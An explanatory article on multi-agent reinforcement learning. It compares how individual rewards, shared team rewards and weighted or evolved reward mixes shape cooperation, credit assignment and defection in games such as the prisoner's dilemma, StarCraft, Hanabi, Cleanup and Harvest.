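# Shared team rewards, individual rewards and evolved reward weights: the kind of cooperation each produces

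## Rewards, policies and cooperation when many agents learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward that grades the result, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) applies this method to several programs in a shared environment, such as robots in one warehouse, players on one side of a video game or language models working on one task. With several learners, designers must also decide whether each program's reward reflects its own gains, the whole group's or a mixture. This choice affects whether the programs cooperate and how well their cooperation holds up when circumstances change. It may also affect whether they could come to value one another's success.

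*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes a learning loop in which the learner, called an agent, observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward as the environment moves to a new state. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations. In practice the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action.

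One run from a starting state to an end point is an episode, and training tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return. Discounting affects cooperation because the benefits of cooperating tend to come late. An agent that leaves the last apple on a tree so that more can grow gives up a reward of 1 now for later apples, which another agent may eat.

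### The Markov game

With several learners, the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all of them do together, their joint action. The standard mathematical frame for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 and to Littman, who carried the idea into reinforcement learning in 1994. A Markov game consists of:

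- a set of N agents, each with its own set of possible actions;
- a set of states;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function for each agent, which also depends on the state and the joint action;
- a discount factor.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and actions. Agents often see only part of the state, and each then acts on its own local observation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this general framework to agents built on language models, with the same definition of each player's expected return.

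Learning in such a game is harder than learning alone because the other agents are part of the environment and are also learning. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the best reply is paper, but as soon as that player adjusts, paper stops being the best reply, even though the rules have not changed.

Researchers sort Markov games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-interest game, every agent receives the same reward, so their interests never conflict. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive games. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, take this division from the economist Thomas Schelling. As McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) note in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences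 in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, Schelling used "mixed" to describe the relation between players, "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition", rather than a player's uncertainty about its own preferences.

A game's class depends on its rewards, which the designer often controls. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents gathering resources scattered over an area, where each resource adds a point and each passing moment subtracts a little. If both agents receive the same reward whenever either collects something, their best plan is to split the area and finish quickly. If each receives points only for what it collects itself, an agent can do better by first racing to the resources nearest its partner and saving its own side for later. The group then takes longer to finish, even though the area and the possible moves are the same.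 A shared reward removes the motive to race, but it makes it harder to work out whose action earned the reward (the credit assignment problem).

### One formula for whose gains count

The foraging example depends on keeping two quantities apart: what the environment pays each agent, and the number that training uses. Let r_j be the gain that the environment pays agent j, and let r̃_i be the reward that trains agent i. Then

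r̃_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j

Agent i's reward is the sum of all agents' gains, with each agent j's gain multiplied by the weight w_ij. The weights form a table with one row for each agent in training. Suppose agent 1 gains 5 and agent 2 gains 0.

| Set-up | Weight on own gain | Weight on each other agent's gain | Rewards for agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 1 | 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Team reward | 1 | 1 | 5 and 5 |
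| Weights set by hand, for example | 1 | 0.5 | 5 and 2.5 |
| Evolved weights | whatever selection keeps | whatever selection keeps | depends on the weights |

When reward weights are evolved, a slower process runs as an outer loop around ordinary training. It tries many sets of weights, copies those of the agents that do best, alters the copies slightly and repeats.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, s = 1 gives individual rewards, and s = 1/n gives everyone the group's average, which is a team reward. Averaging and summing differ only by a constant factor, so they favour the same policies, although the scale of the rewards can affect how smoothly learning runs. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation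 from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, writes the weights as a matrix. The identity matrix is the selfish case, since each agent then counts only its own reward. Because returns are sums of rewards, weighting the rewards at every step is equivalent to weighting the whole episode's returns, provided that all agents share a discount factor.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) adds up the logarithms of the agents' returns. Unlike a plain weighted sum, this favors the worse off, because a given increase counts for more when it goes to an agent with a low return.

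Researchers disagree about whether w_ij measures how much agent i cares about agent j. McKee and colleagues come close to this reading. They describe their agents' concern for the distribution of rewards as an intrinsic motivation, and they borrow from social psychology a distinction between the "given" payoffs set by a game's rules and the "effective" payoffs on which a person acts after taking other people's results into account. In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a set of twenty test environments for agents that both cooperate and compete, Pant and Yu (2026) use the weights to record how far one party's results depend on another's, and they say explicitly that the weights are not assumptions about preferences. Two firms that wish each other well could therefore have weights near zero if neither depended much on the other. For the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels, Pant and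 Yu put a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff in Sony's reward and 0.64 on Sony's payoff in Samsung's reward, because Sony, which relied on Samsung's factories, was the more dependent partner.

The weight sets only how much agent j's gain counts in the reward that strengthens or weakens agent i's behaviour. It does not determine what agent i comes to value, because training might arrive at the same behaviour in several ways. Pant and Yu use the formula to compute private, weighted and team-average rewards from the same payoffs, so when the agents learn to act differently, the cause is the reward and not the environment.

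### The prisoner's dilemma

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives agent 1's gain, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3 and 3 (total 6) | 0 and 5 (total 5) |
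| **Agent 1 defects** | 5 and 0 (total 5) | 1 and 1 (total 2) |

Under individual rewards, agent 1 earns more by defecting whatever agent 2 does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same holds for agent 2, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own move. If both agents instead receive the total as a team reward, cooperating raises that reward from 5 to 6 when the other agent cooperates, and from 2 to 5 when it defects. Cooperation is then always the better move, so the team reward turns a mixed-motive game into a common-interest one without changing the rewards the environment gives.

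Xu and colleagues list the conditions that make a table like this a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if all defect. Both agents must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (3 against 1) and to cooperating alone (3 against 0). The pair's total must also be higher when both cooperate than when one exploits the other (6 against 5), so that they do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns at exploitation, which here would average 2.5 each. Finally, agents must have at least one reason to defect, which can be greed, because 5 beats 3, or fear of being the only one to cooperate, because 1 beats 0. Some social dilemmas contain just one of these reasons, but the prisoner's dilemma contains both, which is why Baker calls it the hardest of the standard cases.

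Researchers also build dilemmas that last thousands of steps, in which cooperation is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single move. In Clean Up, one of the environments that Willis and colleagues use, seven agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only while pollution in a river is below 40%, so some agents must leave the orchard to clean it, but each agent earns more if others do the cleaning.

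### Helping, and the reasons for helping

So far "cooperation" has meant behaviour, such as choosing the move that helps the group or cleaning the river. The word can also refer to a motive. Suppose that in a variant of Clean Up each agent has its own orchard and stretch of river, and three agents leave their orchards to clean a fourth agent's stretch.

Three agents could look the same in a recording yet help their neighbours for different reasons. The first is rewarded for the whole group's apples and helps in order to raise that count. The second helps to get a favour in return, since its neighbour has cleaned for it before and can do so again. The third wants its neighbour to have apples, and would want this even if it gained no score or favour. Whether trained agents have wants in this sense is an open question, and this example supposes that they could.

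The agents that help for the score and for the return favour have an instrumental motive, because they want the neighbour's orchard to do well only for what that brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best one is at the bar on Main Street. This person comes to want to go to Main Street, but only to get the espresso, and if the bar moves, the desire to go there disappears. A chain of such desires has to end in something wanted for its own sake. The agent that simply wants its neighbour to have apples values the neighbour's outcome as such, because its chain of desires ends there.

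The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* notes that people sometimes call any behaviour that benefits others altruistic, whatever its motive, as when a mother bear risks its life for its cubs. In the stricter sense, the benefactor must act for the other's sake, and philosophers still dispute whether humans ever do. Motives can also be mixed, as when a driver slows down near children both out of care for them and for fear of a fine. Some helping may involve no real motive. If training has merely strengthened cleaning whenever dirty water is in view, the agent cleans from habit, and the neighbour's apples play no part.

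An agent that values its partner's outcome might still refuse to cooperate on some moves, to keep the partner from exploiting it. Since an agent can also cooperate without valuing its partner's outcome, an observer has to change the conditions and see which agents keep helping in order to tell their motives apart.

**Partners.** An agent that cleans only so that its neighbour will return the favour has no reason to clean if the neighbour is replaced by a newcomer who will leave tomorrow. The prisoner's dilemma shows how abruptly cooperation can stop when the other side has no chance to respond. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Over ten rounds against it, an agent that always cooperates scores 30 and one that always defects scores 14. The highest score, 32, comes from cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer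 retaliate. Baker reports that reinforcement learners facing such a strategy learn this pattern when the number of rounds is fixed.

Unconditional cooperators have a different weakness with new partners. Baker points out that when agents meet only cooperation in training, their behaviour towards a defector is hard to predict. Baker tested trained agents against a program that always defects and one that always cooperates, and compared how often the agents defected against each. Naive cooperators treat the two alike, while reciprocal agents defect more against the defector. The agents Baker trained with randomly varying reward weights, and with uncertainty about those weights, were reciprocal. The test is good at detecting exploitable behaviour, but it cannot identify a motive, because an agent seeking return favours and an agent that values its partner but protects itself could both pass.

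**Power.** If one agent becomes strong enough to take its neighbour's apples without fear of reprisal, it no longer needs return favours, so they give it no reason to cooperate. Whether an agent that aims at the group's score should cooperate depends on which choice gives the higher total. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 7, one-sided exploitation yields a total of 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The agent should then exploit its partner, and a partner with the same aim should accept a payoff of 0. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to maximising total welfare in general, using the example of a healthy person who must give up a kidney because a stranger would gain more than the donor loses. An agent that values its neighbour's outcome as such has a reason to hold back that does not depend on the neighbour's strength, though other things it values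 might outweigh that reason.

If the designer changes the reward so that it counts only an agent's own apples, an agent that cleans its neighbour's river to raise its reward will stop once it has registered the change. An agent that trades favours will keep cleaning as long as the neighbour can repay it. An agent that values its neighbour's outcome will also keep cleaning, at least at first. But if training continues under the new reward, each trip to the neighbour's river will leave the agent with fewer apples, and training will tend to weaken whatever leads it to go there, including concern for the neighbour.

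## Training a team on one shared reward

When every agent receives the same reward, no agent can raise its own return without raising its teammates' returns too. Maisonhaute and colleagues give this as the main motive for using a team reward, and Du and colleagues call the shared-reward setting arguably the most studied of all. In its simplest form, training on a team reward runs as follows:

1. Each agent receives its own observation and draws an action from its own policy.
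2. The environment takes all the actions together, moves to its next state and returns one number, the team reward.
3. At the end of the episode, the training program adds up the team rewards, discounting later ones, into a single return G.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts every agent's policy, using that same G each time.

For each action that agent i took, the adjustment is

Δθ_i = α · G · ∇ log π_i(a_i | o_i)

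Here θ_i stands for the parameters of agent i's policy network, and π_i(a_i | o_i) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_i after observation o_i. The gradient ∇ log π_i is the direction of change in θ_i that makes that action more probable, and the learning rate α sets the step size. Only the gradient differs between agents, so a high G makes every agent more likely to repeat what it did, whether or not its action helped.

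### How the dilemma disappears

Paying both players of the prisoner's dilemma their combined total made cooperation the better move in every case. That result carries over to other payoffs only within limits. Call the individual payoffs R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, S for cooperating alone and P for mutual defection. Under a team reward, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does if

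2R > T + S > 2P

which reads 6 > 5 > 2 for the payoffs used earlier (3, 5, 0 and 1). The left half belongs to the definition of a social dilemma that Xu and colleagues use, but the right half can fail. Take R = 4, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 3. Under individual rewards this is a dilemma, since each agent gains by defecting and both would do better at 4 than at 3. Under a team reward the possible totals are 8, 5 and 6. An agent whose partner defects now does better to defect as well, because cooperating alone lowers the total from 6 to 5. Both agents earn most when both cooperate, so their interests agree completely, yet two learners that start out defecting can stay there. The team reward has removed the conflict and left a coordination problem.

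Such problems are hard to learn because each agent's teammates are experimenting too. When an agent tries cooperating while its partner still defects, the team's total reward falls, and training makes the agent less likely to cooperate, even though both agents need to. Hysteretic learning, which dates from 2007, counters this by using a larger learning rate to raise an action's estimated value than to lower it. A good result then outweighs several bad ones caused by a teammate's experiments. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a test in which four simulated predators had to catch their prey together, and hysteretic learners did better than learners using an earlier method for the same problem.

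### Who earned the reward

A shared team reward does not show which agent earned it. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents that gather resources on a grid, where each agent sees only the area around it and each resource adds 1 to the team reward. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it. At the same moment, agent B collects another resource out of A's sight. The team reward is 1, so the update makes A more likely to walk away again.

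Suppose the policy stores a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. If A was equally likely to collect or walk away and α is 0.2, this one update wrongly raises the probability that A walks away from 50% to about 55%.

Such errors tend to cancel over many episodes. If B collects a resource half the time, the team reward averages 1.5 when A collects and 0.5 when A walks away, so on average training still pushes A toward collecting. But the reward gets noisier as the team grows. A's own choice always changes it by 1, while the random variation from teammates has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one teammate and 5 with a hundred such teammates. Averaging shrinks this noise only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the number A needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of teammates.

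An agent can also become idle when its teammate learns faster. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrated it with football. Suppose the stronger of two players scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of the stronger one, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. Training therefore teaches the weaker player to stop shooting, so it never gets the practice that might have made it good.

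This idleness has a different cause from free riding. A free rider in Clean Up earns more by leaving the work to others, whereas the idle footballer gets the same reward as its teammate, and both would earn more if it learned a useful role.

Merging the team into one learner that chooses everybody's action does not solve the problem. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Sunehag and colleagues found that even with two agents, the merged learner often settled on a policy in which one agent worked and the other did nothing.

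### Estimating each agent's contribution

One family of remedies compares what happened with what would have happened had one agent acted differently. The oldest version is the difference reward, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2001:

D_i = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, c_i))

In this formula, s is the state, u is the joint action, u₋ᵢ is the actions of all the other agents, and c_i is a default action for agent i, such as standing still. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that leaves agent i out instead of giving it a default action. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so anything agent i does to raise D_i also raises the team reward. The method therefore gives each agent a clearer learning signal without setting agents against each other.

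Its drawback is practical. The training program has to know what the reward would have been, which usually means running the simulation again for every agent, and somebody has to choose a sensible default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a method called COMA that avoids both. It trains a critic, a second network that estimates the return the team can expect from a given state and joint action. This estimate is Q(s, u). COMA then compares the action agent i took with the average over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by how probable each was, while holding the teammates' actions fixed:

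A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ_a π_i(a | o_i) · Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

The sum is the counterfactual baseline. The critic is used only during training, when it receives the full state of the environment. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution.

The gathering example shows what these formulas change. Suppose that A collects or walks away with equal probability, that its default action is to stand still and that only the present step counts:

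| What happens | Team reward | Difference reward for A | COMA's signal for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walks away, B collects | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A collects, B collects | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| A collects, B finds nothing | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| A walks away, B finds nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With either correction, A's credit no longer depends on B's luck. Under COMA, walking away now counts against A even when B scores.

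Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in the strategy game StarCraft. Each fighting unit had its own learner and could see only as far as it could fire. The table gives the average percentage of battles won. The independent learners used no shared critic, and the middle column gives results for a critic that received the whole state but used an ordinary baseline.

| Battle, with equal forces on each side | Independent learners, better of two versions | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
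|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added between 4 and 10 points. Giving the critic the whole state added more in three of the four battles.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value decomposition takes another route. Sunehag and colleagues assumed that the team's expected return is roughly a sum of parts, one for each agent:

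Q_tot ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + …

Each agent's part depends only on what that agent has observed (h_i) and its own action. Training compares only the sum of the parts with the team reward, so no agent's network is given a target for its own part. The split emerges because A's network can't predict a resource that B collects out of A's sight, so the sum fits best when B's part accounts for it. After training, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own part, and these choices together maximise the sum.

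Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-player tasks. Designs built on this method, called value-decomposition networks (VDN), clearly beat both the merged learner and the independent learners. In Fetch, where two agents carry items back from the far side of a map, each agent's learned part of the value rose shortly before that agent's own deliveries. On the hardest Fetch map, which has a single narrow corridor, idleness still occurred when the agents had separate networks, and giving them one shared network fixed it.

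A plain sum is also a crude model of teamwork. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a two-step game. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between a safe game that always gives the team 7 and a risky one that gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of two parts can match the risky game's rewards, because the two matching outcomes would have to add up to the same total as the two mismatched ones, and here the totals are 8 and 2. The closest sum values the best outcome at 6.5. VDN learned almost exactly that value, so it chose the safe game and earned 7.

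Their own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a mixing network and keeps one condition:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX requires that when any agent's part goes up, the team's total must not go down, so the best choice for each agent's part is also the best for the team. The mixing network, which sees the full state, is needed only during training. QMIX learned the true value of 8 in the risky game and chose it. It cannot exactly represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, such as one that pays 2 when both choose A, 8 when both choose B and 1 when their choices differ.

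Rashid and colleagues also built a larger benchmark from StarCraft II, with 14 battles and up to 27 learning agents. QMIX won the highest share of battles overall. COMA came last, behind even independent learners that received the raw team reward with no correction for each agent's contribution. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to the independent learners' ability to reuse stored experience, whereas COMA had to learn from fresh play. Using experience efficiently mattered more there than better credit assignment. QTRAN can represent more games than QMIX, but it barely beat the independent learners on fairly easy battles because its training objective was hard to optimise.

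### Remedies in recent use

Du and colleagues describe a method that adds a learned intrinsic reward for each agent to the team reward. The agents then receive different rewards, but an outer training process adjusts the intrinsic rewards to raise the team's return.

When designers can measure each agent's gains, they can use them to train agents towards the team's total. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (January 2026) takes this approach. The paper notes that adding up the gains loses information, since gains of 5 and 0 and gains of 2 and 3 both give a team reward of 5. The method needs to know which agents affect which others. It assumes that each agent can infer this from what it sees nearby, an assumption that often fails in practice.

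Counterfactual credit has meanwhile spread to teams with fixed roles, including teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) returns to the original idea of removing one agent and measuring the change:

credit for agent i = R_joint − R_without i

A positive number means the agent improved the result, and zero or less means it was redundant or harmful in that run. *COSAC* (2026) deals with teams whose members act one after another and share one reward at the end, as when one program drafts code and the next corrects it. An early agent's credit includes its effect on the agents that follow. COSAC estimates this credit from the team's existing runs, without extra reward evaluations. It also uses no critic, because critics like COMA's are hard to train for such large systems.

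Of the classical remedies, these 2026 methods develop only counterfactual comparison further. VDN and QMIX need a value for every available action, so they suit agents that choose from a short list. A StarCraft II unit has a maximum of 7 to 70 actions, while an agent that writes text has no such list.

### Division of labour and sacrifice

Fetch shows the division of labour that a team reward can produce. The team scores 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it brings the item home, and a new item then becomes available to either agent. The agents do best by alternating, with one reaching the far side as the other gets back, though no rule assigns the turns. When both agents share one network, Sunehag and colleagues add a label identifying each agent, so that the network can play two different roles. With these labels, agents learned the single-corridor version of Fetch perfectly.

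A team reward can also produce sacrifice. In Checkers, another of their tasks, a wall of lemons separates two agents from the apples. An apple adds 10 points to the team's reward if the more sensitive agent eats it and 1 if the other does. A lemon subtracts the same amounts. The best play is for the less sensitive agent to eat lemons until the path is clear and then leave the apples to its partner. If it eats one lemon and its partner eats one apple, the team gains 9 points, but with the roles swapped the team would lose 9.

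Under individual rewards, the lemon-eater would end with −1, so it would have no reason to eat. Foerster and colleagues note that individual rewards often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the good of the group. In their StarCraft experiments, all units share one reward, which is the damage the team inflicts minus half the damage it suffers, plus bonuses for kills and victory. A unit that loses 10 points of health so that a teammate can inflict 10 points of damage raises every unit's reward by 5, including its own.

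Eating the lemon is therefore a sacrifice in terms of the reward the environment gives the agent, but a gain in the signal used to train it.

### Hide-and-seek: cooperation inside the team, conflict outside it

A team reward covers only the agents that share it. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* (2019) describes an experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each hider received +1 if all hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Each round began with time for the hiders to prepare, during which the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward.

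Under this rule, a perfectly hidden hider still receives −1 if its teammate stands in the open, so protecting its teammate matters as much to its reward as protecting itself. The two teams' interests are completely opposed.

Each agent acted on its own observations and memory, but as with COMA, training could use information that the agents lacked, here about hidden objects and other players. OpenAI trained the agents with the algorithms it had used for OpenAI Five, an AI team that played Dota 2 and whose designers increased reward sharing step by step.

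The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps, yet they learned to use both. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders then learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers. OpenAI counted up to six such strategies and counterstrategies, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. With smaller batches of experience per update, the agents never learned to defend against ramps in the time allowed.

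Much of the cooperation within each team came from the conflict between the teams, because every advance by one side required better teamwork from the other. The same reward also reinforced anything the hiders did that made the seekers do worse, and nothing in it could have taught a hider to value how well the seekers did.

The skills also carried over only weakly to new tasks. When OpenAI tested the trained agents on tasks such as moving objects precisely, they did only slightly better than agents trained from scratch on many of them. The agents could build a shelter during hide-and-seek but could not apply that skill elsewhere with only a little further training.

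### Partners the agents did not train with

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits as well as to the task, and some of those habits are arbitrary. Suppose two agents must pull the same one of ten identical levers to earn a point. A pair that trains together will settle on one lever and then earn a point every time. If agents from separate training runs are paired, they match only about one time in ten, because each run settled on a lever at random. The team reward during training did not depend on whether an agent from another run would choose the same lever.

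In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play. During training, it randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for one of the partners, so they can't rely on an arbitrary convention. If nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9, ordinary training settles on one of the nine, and agents that weren't trained together then get about 0.11 on average. With relabelling, the nine become indistinguishable, and the best choice is the tenth lever, which gives 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way.

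The Other-Play training method was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. A perfect team score is 25. Strong agents of the time averaged about 24 with the partners they had trained with but fewer than 3 with agents from separate runs of the same algorithm, because they had developed private codes for their hints. Other-Play, which shuffled the card colours during training, made scores with unfamiliar agents several times higher and barely lowered scores with training partners. Its agents also did better in a small trial with people.

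The same weakness appeared with human partners in the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score together for each dish. Micah Carroll and colleagues reported in 2019 that agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together but much worse with people. The agents acted as if a human partner would move like a copy, and got in the way when the person did not. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues got good results with people without using human data, by training an agent with varied partners, including versions saved early in training, when they were still clumsy.

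Du and colleagues consider this kind of variety a central requirement for cooperating with strangers. They also describe agents that learn good responses to a set of known teammate types, then judge from a new partner's actions which type it most resembles. The Hanabi and Overcooked failures show how much of a team's skill can depend on familiar partners, even when all the players have the same interests. An agent that meets a stranger with its own aims must also work out whom to trust, and it has had no chance to learn this if it has always shared its reward with its partners.

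## Training each agent on its own reward

Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a team reward. When agent A in the gathering example walks away from a resource, it receives 0 even if B is collecting resources out of sight, so training no longer credits A for what B collects. But A's reward also leaves out how A's actions affect B. When their interests conflict, agents that learn independently usually end up defecting against each other, even when they would all earn more by cooperating.

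### The slide towards defection

Take the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting, 0 for being exploited, 1 for mutual defection). Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. Agent 1's expected reward is

V₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and its slope in agent 1's own choice is

∂V₁/∂p = −(1 + q)

The slope is negative for every q, so each update lowers p, and agent 2's updates lower q for the same reason. The slope is steepest, at −2, when the partner always cooperates. If both agents start at one half, each expects a reward of 2.25 per round. Agent 1 gains 0.015 by lowering p by 0.01, but loses 0.035 when agent 2 lowers q by the same amount. Neither agent's update accounts for the loss it causes the other, and both agents' rewards fall to 1.

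Playing many rounds does not by itself stop agents from sliding into defection. Cooperating could earn an agent more if its partner cooperated more often after a cooperative move than after a defection. But a new policy is close to random, so it hardly responds to the other agent's moves. Against such a partner defection earns the most, so both agents learn to defect, and soon neither can respond to defection by withdrawing cooperation. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran this case 50 times in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 a round and mutual defection −2, and independent learners finished with an average of −1.98.

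### Cleanup and Harvest

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperation in real dilemmas is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees, whereas in the payoff table it is a single move. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, whose long-run returns against each other satisfy the same inequalities as the payoffs in such a table. To apply the definition, a researcher picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and a threshold that divides the two sets.

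Two games of this kind recur throughout the research. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets them up for five agents, each of which sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares. An apple is worth 1 point in both games.

**Cleanup** is a five-agent version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game described earlier. At each step, new waste appears with probability 0.5 until it covers 40% of the river. Apple growth slows in proportion to the waste and stops when the waste reaches 40%. Every episode starts at that limit, so no agent earns anything until one leaves the field to clean.

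**Harvest** needs no cleaning, but apples grow back only near other apples:

| Apples close to an empty spot | Chance of regrowth at each step | Average wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 |

If an agent takes the last apple in a patch, it gains 1 point, but no more apples grow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. If it leaves the apple, it gains nothing now, and any of the other four agents may take that apple or whatever grows from it.

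In both games an agent can also fire a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. To confirm that the games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues altered the rules to force some agents to cooperate or defect, then compared their returns. In Harvest, for example, they stopped some agents from picking apples where they had grown sparse. The returns met the conditions for a dilemma in both games. Even with the fining beam, ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game.

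### The first experiments, in 2017

The first two studies in this line of work predate those games and used simple learners. Each agent trained its own network without accounting for the other agents' learning.

Leibo and colleagues began with a two-agent game called Gathering, in which apples grow back after a set delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired most where apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. When Leibo and colleagues played the less aggressive policies against the more aggressive ones, the returns formed a prisoner's dilemma.

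In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey, and both receive a reward for a capture if both are near. Wolfpack also produced a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more cooperative there and more aggressive in Gathering. More capable learners are therefore not always more cooperative. In each game, the larger network helped agents learn the more complicated behaviour, which was hunting together in Wolfpack and aiming at a moving rival in Gathering.

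Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a forerunner of Harvest in which a hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents got better at finding apples without depleting the stock. Then they became so efficient that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, their total harvest recovered and slightly passed its starting level.

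The recovery came from fighting. Agents had learned to knock out rivals and take their apples, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the stock had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to knock each other out, harvesting was much less sustainable. A high group total is therefore weak evidence that a group has learned to cooperate.

### Retaliation in repeated play

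Self-interested agents can nevertheless have a reason to cooperate if they are likely to meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner. Suppose also that the partner cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects forever. An agent facing this partner compares two totals:

- cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ);
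- defecting now earns 5, then 1 in every later round: 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/2

With a 60% chance of meeting again, cooperating earns 7.5 and defecting earns 6.5. With a 40% chance, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns about 5.7. For other payoffs, cooperating earns more when the chance of meeting again is above (T − R)/(T − P), the gain from defecting once divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection.

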